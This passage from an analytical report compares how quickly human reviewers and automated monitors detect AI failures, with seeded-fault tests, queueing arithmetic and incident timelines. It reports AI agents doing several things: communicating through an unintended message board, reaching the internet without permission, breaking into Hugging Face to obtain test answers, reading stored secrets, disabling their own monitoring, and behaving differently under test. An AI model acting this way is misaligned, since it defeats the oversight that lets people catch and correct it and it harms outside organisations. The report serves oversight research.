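Studies from 2026 examined a different arrangement, in which an AI agent does the work and a person is responsible for it. In Anthropic's trial, specialists with an agent apparently made fewer serious mistakes than others did without one. Ma and colleagues found that professionals who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work. These results are compatible, because Anthropic's specialists all knew the subject well, whereas the skills of the other group varied. A person who cannot judge the agent's work adds little to it and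 may approve its mistakes.

### Seeded-fault tests of the whole system

Airport security has used planted faults for years. The United States Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons into the live X-ray pictures its officers examine and records how often they notice. This measures how officers perform during ordinary work, when they may be bored or short of time. It also makes targets more common, which should help officers stay alert. Medical laboratories must similarly process samples whose contents are known to the organisers but not to the laboratory, or face penalties. Pistillo and colleagues cite both practices as precedents for AI companies.

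Apollo Research tested two automated monitors by inserting failures of varying severity into real records of agents at work and counting the failures they missed. The monitors were the one in Anthropic's auto mode, which checks the actions of its coding agent, and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate either its human review or the automated summaries that reviewers receive. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

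Apollo runs tests of this kind for both companies, so it has an interest here, but the gap it describes is serious. Dissanayake's study suggests that capable people could miss more than half of the faults that automatic checks miss. The people in that study were programmers trying to finish a task in a laboratory. Professional safety reviewers reading a flagged transcript might do far better, but neither the companies nor anyone else can know without a test.

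Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole system by the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that neither the monitors nor the people identify. Testers would have to plant the flaws across all agent activity. If they used only the transcripts that people already read, the result would measure the reviewers' sensitivity but not how little of the activity they read. A company would need both the system-wide figure and the reviewers' sensitivity to know whether to train its reviewers or give them more to read.

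The number of planted faults limits how precisely a test can measure reviewers' performance. If reviewers catch all of n faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 could therefore still miss 15% of such faults, and a company would need about 300 successes in a row to show a miss rate below 1%. At Anthropic's reported pace of 50 transcripts a week, with one in ten planted, collecting 300 would take more than a year. A rough estimate would take 20 weeks if reviewers catch about half the faults, because 100 planted faults would be enough to measure that rate to within ten percentage points.

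Faults that testers invent may also be easier or harder than real ones. The success rates on two of Dissanayake's tasks, 8% and 75%, show how much results depend on the choice of task, so records of past incidents are a better source of faults than a tester's imagination. The test also needs cases without faults, since a reviewer who flagged every case would otherwise get a perfect score. People and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that the results would therefore probably overstate how much a system detects in normal use.

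Testers could extend the method to decisions. Companies still reserve some choices for people, such as whether to release a new model, but an agent may prepare the case that those people approve. Testers could occasionally slip in a proposal with a serious flaw and count how often the decision-makers reject it. Anthropic's specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, but they were choosing between two defensible options. Testing with flawed proposals would show whether people also follow an agent when it is wrong.

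## Who noticed first in real AI failures

Researchers who plant a fault know what it is and when it started, but when a system fails in ordinary use, the company has to work out both afterwards, usually from its own logs. The table gives four points in time for each of six failures.

| Failure | Began | First noticed | Understood | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flattering ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | Before release, by some expert testers, who did not identify the fault | 27 April | 28 to 29 April |
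| Three faults in Claude's answers | 5 August 2025 | Early August, by users | By 12 September | 4 to 12 September |
| Three faulty changes to Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | March, by users | By 20 April | 7, 10 and 20 April |
| Unauthorised messages and internet use by OpenAI's agents | 12 May 2026 | Late May, by an internal team | After 19 July | From 19 July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 13 July |
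| OpenAI agent online during training | Reported September 2026 | Within 15 minutes, by monitoring | Under human review 3 minutes after the flag | After about 2.5 hours |

A better monitor can shorten the wait between the first two times. The later waits depend mainly on people and were longer in most of these cases.

### Users who noticed that Claude had got worse

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's assistant Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms that three separate faults in the computing systems that run the model were degrading some answers.

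The first fault began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to one version, Claude Sonnet 4, according to the postmortem. If it affected requests at random, someone who sent 50 in a day had about a one in three chance of encountering it. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. On 29 August a change to its systems made the fault much more common, and complaints jumped, but staff did not connect them to the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault peaked on 31 August, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, encountered it at some point.

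Anthropic's customer incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that two of the faults ended on 4 and 5 September. By 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, the company had found the causes of all of them. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's admission that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. This is easy to understand for the early weeks, when the fault was small. If Claude normally answers 80% of a test's 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone moves the score by more than a percentage point between runs, while a fault that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower it by about 0.6 points. At its peak, however, the same fault could have lowered the score by almost 13 points, which would have been obvious. Either the test questions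 did not pass through the faulty systems, or most of the affected answers were still good enough to pass.

Users, rather than expert reviewers, noticed these faults before automated measures detected them. Together, users read nearly every answer, far more than any review team does. But their specificity is poor because they also complain about things that haven't changed. A company can combine the two approaches by counting complaints automatically and comparing the count with its record of recent changes. The jump on 29 August would have been a good candidate for flagging this way. Privacy rules limited Anthropic staff's access to the affected conversations, which slowed the investigation.

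Much the same happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, none of which staff could at first reproduce through tests or their own use of the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the agent reasoned by default, so that users would wait less. Its tests had measured a slight loss of quality, which staff judged acceptable. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
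- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent keep forgetting its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug passed reviews by people and by software, as well as several kinds of automated test. Staff took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their own sessions. They fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the agent to write more briefly, after weeks of tests had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop in one measure, and staff removed the instruction on 20 April.

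Only the second case is a clear example of people noticing what automated checks had missed. In the first, the tests detected the loss, but people misjudged how much it mattered. In the third, automated testing found the harm once staff ran the right test.

Anthropic also had two of its models review the faulty code from 26 March. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging for model-based reviewers, but it covers a single bug that staff already knew about, and Anthropic gives no count of false alarms.

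### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. Results generally looked good in tests on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. OpenAI released the update even though some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release felt that this one was "slightly off".

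The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a more flattering model could do better in both. OpenAI had added a training reward based on these ratings, and it thinks this helped to weaken the signal that had kept flattery under control. Nothing else in the release process measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

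The testers gave an early but vague warning. None of them named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, but it does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody can calculate the specificity of their unease.

It was still a good reason to wait. Delaying an update for a week does much less damage than giving every user a harmful one, just as checking a correctly placed breathing tube does less damage than leaving a misplaced one in. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on this kind of evidence even when the numbers look good.

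After the release, staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company recognised the flattery in three days, while Anthropic took weeks to trace the Claude faults. One likely reason is that the update changed the model's behaviour for everyone, while the first Claude fault initially affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

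### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability they were taking. OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates of the warnings it had received.

People noticed the first sign. From 12 May, agents in training used an internal server as a message board to communicate with one another, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the incident in July either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance.

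The next warning came on 27 June, when an automated cybersecurity tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice. Staff may have assumed that a hacking test would set off a hacking alarm when working as intended. Clinicians face the same difficulty when a carbon dioxide trace is flat during a cardiac arrest, because the arrest can seem to explain it.

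Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice it until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

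At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the cybersecurity tool raised another alert, this time about what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they made the connection on 20 July, when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found and learned that it had already done so because the attackers had used them.

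The internal team's observation came about a month before the first automated alert, and the break-in began two weeks after that alert. OpenAI therefore had time to act on warnings from both people and software. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that the company overlooked or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day it writes that they "should have".

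### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had a monitor that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitor was not running on these tests. Its sensitivity therefore made no difference, as in the intensive care deaths where no capnograph was attached.

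OpenAI removes some safeguards from hacking tests because they would stop the model from showing what it can do. That justifies switching off a filter that blocks hacking, but not doing without a monitor that only reads, since reading does not change the score. The technical report suggests instead that the monitor was missing because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding work and had not extended it to all its research.

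Anthropic had a similar gap. It reported incidents in hacking tests involving three Claude models, the earliest in April 2026. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring the company normally uses to prevent misuse. Sabin notes that Anthropic disclosed its models' attacks on real systems in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, so the earliest incidents went unreported for about three months.

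OpenAI claimed after the event that the safeguards in its products would have caught the Hugging Face activity. The evidence for this claim varies by safeguard.

The evidence is weakest for the filter that looks for dangerous hacking tasks. OpenAI found that this filter would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But the whole test consists of hacking, so the filter would presumably also have flagged agents that attacked only their assigned target, and could not have distinguished them from agents attacking a real company.

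A second safeguard, called auto-review, has another model check an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This test is more relevant because auto-review judges individual actions. But OpenAI chose records it knew contained dangerous actions, describes the experiments as preliminary, and doesn't report how often auto-review wrongly flagged harmless work.

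OpenAI estimates that the late August version of its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff by 10 July, more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face and at least nine days before the alert that actually started the response. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour, so this may have been an easier test than a new kind of failure would be. Codex's monitors in the study by Cao and colleagues likewise did better on failures they had already seen.

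The claim is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A reviewer would have found that suspicious at the time. It is less certain that an alert would have prevented the break-in, because the people who received the 27 June alert identified the right test and then let it continue.

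### Flagged in 15 minutes, stopped after two and a half hours

OpenAI reported another incident in September 2026, in which the monitoring worked but the response was slow. An agent reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for 2.5 hours before the company stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

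If all these times count from the moment the agent got online, about 130 of the 150 minutes passed after human review had begun. An instant flag would have saved at most 15 minutes, while halving the time from the start of review to the stop would have saved more than an hour.

The response on 19 July was even slower, with the first attempts to stop the runs coming five and a half hours after the alert. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had begun to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The alert came early enough for a faster response to have prevented this.

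OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a run continued unless someone made the case for stopping it. "No trace = wrong place" changed the default for breathing tubes in the same way. Under OpenAI's new rule, the agent in the September incident would have stopped after about 45 minutes, if its alert counted as one of the most severe.

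Half an hour can still be too long. On 11 July, an agent posted Hugging Face's credentials for others to use only 26 minutes after the company's internal data first leaked. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. This would remove the human delay, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI's earlier monitor reviewed coding agents' sessions only after they ended and took up to 30 minutes to rate each one, according to AINews. It might not have flagged a two-and-a-half-hour run until three hours after it began. The monitor in the September incident must have been checking the agent while it worked.

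### A hundred thousand flags a week

A person can start reviewing a case within three minutes only if few flags reach people. Pistillo and colleagues report roughly 100,000 flags a week at Anthropic, or about one every six seconds. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reading them all would require more than 400 full-time reviewers. People now read about 50 of them, which is roughly a day's work for one person.

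Software chooses those 50 transcripts and AI summarises them, so what reviewers see depends on how well the software chooses. Suppose 100 of the week's flags are serious failures. If the software chose at random, reviewers would see one about every 20 weeks. If it chose perfectly, all 50 transcripts would show serious failures, and the other 50 failures would go unread.

A company with this many flags could still apply OpenAI's 30-minute rule to the most severe ones. If 1% of 100,000 weekly flags needed an immediate response, the people on duty would receive about six an hour. If each took the full half hour, the company would need three people on duty at all times. A large company could afford that, but it would leave the other 99,000 flags to software.

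Unlike a patient monitored by a capnograph, AI agents can also switch off parts of their own monitoring, and Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that they have sometimes done so during routine work.

### Failures that never become public

These six cases are not a fair sample of AI failures, because companies choose most of what they publish and control much of the evidence even when they publish a great deal. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI.

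Some failures become public only because somebody outside the company reports them. Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, describes how a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, although some employees said they had known about it for weeks. A list of cases compiled from OpenAI's own publications before then would not have included it.

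Failures that nobody noticed go unreported, and there may be many. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was spending $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of data. The scale of the search suggests that neither monitors nor people had noticed much of the activity when it happened.

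The sample also leaves out successes, because when a monitor blocks a bad action in the first second, there is usually no harm and no reason to publish a long report. The British airway audit had the same gap.

Suppose that an AI company has 100 serious failures in a year. Its monitors immediately stop 90 of them, users notice another 6, and nobody notices the last 4. If the company publishes only the known failures that affected customers, it will publish six cases, all of which users noticed first. The monitors caught 90% of the failures, but someone who read only those six cases might conclude that monitors are useless.

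The published cases can therefore show that a type of failure happens, and sometimes why people or monitors missed it, but not how often each detects a failure first. To estimate that, a company would have to log every confirmed failure, including those its monitors stopped immediately, and record who or what detected it and when. It would also have to inspect a random sample of unflagged activity.

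## Calculating which detects a failure sooner

A short calculation can show what determines whether a monitor or a person finds a failure first. It uses three numbers: how often failures occur, what share of outputs each method examines, and how often the method recognises a failure when it examines one.

### The average wait

Suppose an AI system produces r bad outputs a day, at random times. A method examines a share c of all outputs (its coverage) and recognises a bad output with probability s when it examines one (its sensitivity). Its chance of detecting any given bad output is therefore q = c × s.

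Let n be the average number of bad outputs up to and including the first one the method detects. There is always at least one. With probability 1 − q the method misses it and is back where it started, with another n to go on average. So

n = 1 + (1 − q) × n

which gives n = 1 ÷ q. Bad outputs arrive 1 ÷ r days apart on average, so the average wait for the first detection, in days, is

wait = 1 ÷ (r × c × s)

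Any delay before somebody acts comes on top of this.

The main assumption behind "back where it started" is that misses are independent, so missing one bad output doesn't make the method more likely to miss the next. The failure rate must also stay constant. Statisticians who study factory inspection often assume much the same about the product. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define a process as in "statistical control" if every item has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others.

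The same formula applies to factory inspection. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge proposed a plan for continuous production in which an inspector checks only a random fraction f of the items for much of the time. If a share p of items is defective, an average of 1 ÷ (f × p) items pass before the inspector finds a defect, according to Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*. This version counts items instead of days and applies to an inspector who never overlooks a defect.

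### Ten bad outputs among ten thousand

As an invented example, suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 10 of them are bad. An expert reads a random 1% of the outputs and recognises 90% of the bad ones she reads. She detects 10 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.09 bad outputs a day, or one about every 11 days on average. A monitor checks every output but detects only 40% of the bad ones. That is four a day, or one every 6 hours on average.

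The monitor detects a failure 44 times as fast, although it is less than half as good at judging outputs. On average, the first bad output it flags is the second or third to occur, while the first one the expert finds is about the 111th. Both waits vary a lot around their averages. The chance that a method has still found nothing after time t is e^(−t ÷ average wait), so one time in 20 the expert would need more than 33 days and the monitor more than 18 hours.

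But people still have to confirm the monitor's flags. If its specificity is 99%, it raises about 100 false flags a day along with the four true ones, so only about 4% of its flags are true. If people can read 50 of the 104 flags, chosen at random, and recognise 90% of the true ones among them, they confirm 4 × (50 ÷ 104) × 0.9 = 1.7 failures a day, and the average wait rises to about 14 hours.

That is still far better than random reading, because the people who read flags find 19 times as many failures as the expert while reading half as much. A much less sensitive monitor could still be useful. At this rate of false flags, a sensitivity of only 2% would match the expert's 11 days, because the flagged outputs would contain failures at twice the ordinary rate, which would make up for reading half as many.

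In practice, the share of flags that are correct can be much lower than 4%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Someone reading 50 of these alerts a day would find a real one about every 200 days.

### When people cannot read every flag

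Once a monitor raises more flags than people can read, making it more sensitive may not help. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) proves a simple version of this for cybersecurity teams. In its model, people investigate every flag up to their capacity, and the number of useful investigations is the number of flags investigated multiplied by the share of flags that are real. Above that capacity, extra flags add no useful investigations if the share of real flags stays the same, and reduce them if the share falls. The model leaves out queues and random variation.

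The share usually falls because a lower threshold lets in weaker evidence. The next table shows the same monitor at three settings. At each setting, people read up to 50 flags a day and recognise 90% of the real ones.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags a day | Failures confirmed a day | Average wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 30% | 99.7% | 33 | 2.7 | 9 hours |
| Original | 40% | 99% | 104 | 1.7 | 14 hours |
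| Loose | 60% | 95% | 506 | 0.5 | 45 hours |

The most sensitive setting takes the longest to find failures, so a company that tuned its monitor for sensitivity alone would detect them five times more slowly than with the strict setting.

*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) instead bases the threshold on how many alerts staff can consider. In its example, operators can consider one alert a minute on average, and the detectors will produce about 1.5 million scores. A fixed threshold calculated from those two figures produced 0.64 alerts a minute. A threshold that adapted to recent scores produced 0.43 a minute and spread the alerts more evenly.

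It matters that flags are evenly spaced, because people fall behind when many arrive at once. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst decides in time, the payment goes through, and the bank cannot reverse it. One rule used fixed thresholds, sending payments with high scores to analysts and automatically blocking those with the highest. Another raised its threshold for alerts as the queue grew.

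With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule, largely because automatic blocking uses no analyst time. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unread, compared with 12% for the queue-aware rule, and the losses were about equal at 32% and 31%. Matching analysts' shifts to the daily pattern of payments cut the fixed rule's expired alerts from 52% to 2% without adding hours. These results come from a simulation of particular rules, and Zeimarani and colleagues consider the absolute losses optimistic.

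In the worked example people choose flags at random, but a real team may take them in order of arrival. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed the output of five intrusion detectors with a cap of ten alerts. Earlier alerts filled the queue, so the cap discarded both genuine candidates, which came from a single episode, even though four of the five detectors had flagged them. In another dataset, a cap of ten kept both attacks, but a cap of five lost them.

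Unlike a hospital, an AI company can also slow down the source of its alarms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds this limit, it recommends that the company delay the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

### When the expert is faster

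The monitor's advantage is that it checks every output, which hardly matters when a fault affects all of them. If a faulty update spoiled all 10,000 daily outputs, an expert who reads 100 a day, spread evenly round the clock, would notice after about 16 minutes on average. A monitor that recognises 40% of the faulty outputs would need about 22 seconds, but few companies could make use of the difference. If the monitor took half an hour to report the fault, the expert would be faster.

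Monitors that compare outputs with one another can miss a fault that all the outputs share, because none stands out. In the audit system that Boston and colleagues tested, a fixed rule flagged misread documents about 46 times in every run. The two quality checks that compared each document with others in the same run raised only 79 findings across all 220 runs. The flattering ChatGPT update also affected everyone. Some expert testers sensed a problem before its release, even though the test results looked good.

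Experts also win when they can read everything. If a system produces 200 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is bad, people who read them all with 90% sensitivity find the first bad one after 5.6 days on average. A monitor with 40% sensitivity takes 12.5 days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for such full review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. At ten minutes each, 200 outputs take 33 hours, or about five full-time reviewers.

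If the number of outputs doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers can either read half the outputs properly or read them all in half the time each. Reading them all is better only if the reviewers' sensitivity stays above 45%. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that it may not stay that high. When patent examiners are promoted and have fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

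Neither method helps much if a single failure does its damage before anyone can respond. In one Pix fraud documented by Brazil's central bank, the criminals moved the stolen money on within two to four minutes of receiving it. Banks need one to three minutes just to notify each other. In 2025, the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims. Zeimarani and colleagues conclude that banks must stop most such fraud before the payment settles.

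For AI agents, the equivalent is to hold a risky action until a check has finished. The share of failures stopped then matters more than the wait for the first detection. In the worked example, that share is 40% if the monitor can block outputs by itself and 0.9% if only the expert can. An expert could still do better by finding the fault before release. Holding actions for people to check also slows agents down, and Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that its agents' sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

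The expert's advantage is clearest for a type of fault to which the monitor has zero sensitivity. The monitor never detects such a fault, however many outputs it checks. The expert still finds it in about 11 days, if she recognises it as often as other faults.

### Checking again with the same blind spot

A test that reports only average sensitivity cannot distinguish between two very different monitors that both average 40%. Suppose a single fault produces ten bad outputs a day. If the first monitor has a 40% chance of recognising each bad output, whatever caused it, it detects the fault after 6 hours on average. The second monitor recognises every bad output from 40% of the possible faults and none from the rest, so it detects the fault after 2.4 hours if the fault is among that 40%, and otherwise never detects it.

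Running the check twice would help the monitor whose misses are independent, but no number of repeats would help the all-or-nothing monitor. With two checks, the independent monitor would miss 60% of 60%, or 36%, so its sensitivity would rise to 64% and its wait would drop to less than 4 hours.

Most monitors probably fall between these extremes, because some failures are harder than others for every method. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show that the value of combining methods depends on how good each one is and on how far they depend on each other. Suppose a monitor misses 90% of hard failures and 30% of easy ones, and half of all failures are hard. It misses 60% overall. Two runs miss 81% of the hard failures and 9% of the easy ones, which is 45% overall instead of 36%. For two runs whose luck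 is otherwise independent,

share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

where the variance measures how much the miss rate differs between failures. Here it is 0.36 + 0.09.

Panels of AI judges, the model-based reviewers that many companies use, show strong dependence of this kind. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

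independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, so the panel was worth only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that a second run added only 0.11.

Using several different models can still catch many more mistakes than using one. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models look for mistakes in a set of test questions that experts had already corrected. The best model identified 13 of the 24 known issues exactly, and the five together identified 20. If all five had been as good as the best one and their misses had been independent, they would have found 23 or 24. The other four were weaker, so the models' tendency to miss the same issues explains only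 part of the gap. People would also have to read the false reports from all five.

### What a small random sample adds

If a monitor cannot see some kinds of fault, people will find them only by reading outputs that it did not flag. Suppose the monitor in the worked example recognises all the bad outputs from one fault, which produces four a day, and none from another, which produces six. People can read 100 items a day and recognise 90% of the failures they read. They can divide their time between flags and random outputs:

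| Flags read a day | Random outputs read a day | Average wait, fault the monitor sees | Average wait, fault it cannot see |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 7 hours | Never found |
| 80 | 20 | 9 hours | 93 days |
| 50 | 50 | 14 hours | 37 days |
| 0 | 100 | 28 days | 19 days |

Moving half the reading from flagged outputs to random ones delays finding the visible fault by seven hours, but people then find the hidden fault in about five weeks instead of never. That seems worthwhile unless the visible fault is very dangerous. Giving up the flags altogether would not be worthwhile, because the visible fault would then take four weeks to find.

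Five weeks is still slow. To bring the average down to one week, people would have to read about 265 random outputs a day. An average is also a weak promise, and Hryniewicz describes how Dodge set a limit on the chance of missing everything in N items,

(1 − f × p)ᴺ ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable chance. For a 95% chance of finding the hidden fault within a week, people would have to read about 790 outputs a day, after allowing for the 10% of failures they overlook.

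Random samples work much better for common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI companies' researchers about work that AI helped to produce, to check that somebody understands it. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, and if 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. At the worked example's failure rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to read about 4,600 outputs for the same chance, which would take 46 days at 100 a day.

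Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for signs of risk when failures are rare. They would still select some of the audited work at random, so that the results reveal trends, and would not let auditors skip it.

Random choice also helps with agents that may behave differently when they expect a check. An agent could learn the pattern if the inspector took every nth item, which is one of the sampling methods Hryniewicz lists. Statisticians have calculated how bad a factory's output could get if an all-knowing "evil demon" were trying to outsmart the inspector. That case is less far-fetched for an AI agent that can sometimes tell when it is being tested than for a factory, where critics consider it hardly realistic.

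*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards institute NIST, describes sampling as a middle way between no inspection and full inspection, which factories can use when full inspection costs too much, takes too long or destroys the product. The United States military sampled bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have used them all up.

Dodge's plan also changes the amount of inspection depending on what the inspector finds. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains, the inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction. One defect sends the inspector back to checking everything. A later version checks the next four units first. If a faulty update has raised the failure rate to 16%, the chance that at least one of those four is bad is about 50%, compared with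 0.4% at the worked example's ordinary rate. An AI company could do the same with little extra work by reading a few neighbouring outputs whenever a reviewer finds a bad one.

Experience with one AI agent system in daily use suggests that people notice faults that nobody planned for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports that 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the system's silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user would found the most failures. The study collected failures that the tests had missed, so it cannot show how tests and people compare overall. The system's developers also had a language model criticise the previous day's outputs, and this check found real faults, including two in itself.

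A random sample limits the wait only if the readers recognise the fault. Dissanayake's programmers fixed silent faults 39% of the time. If readers detected the hidden fault at that rate, the wait in the evenly divided case would rise from 37 days to about 85. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving a share of decisions to people, partly to preserve the skills needed for oversight.
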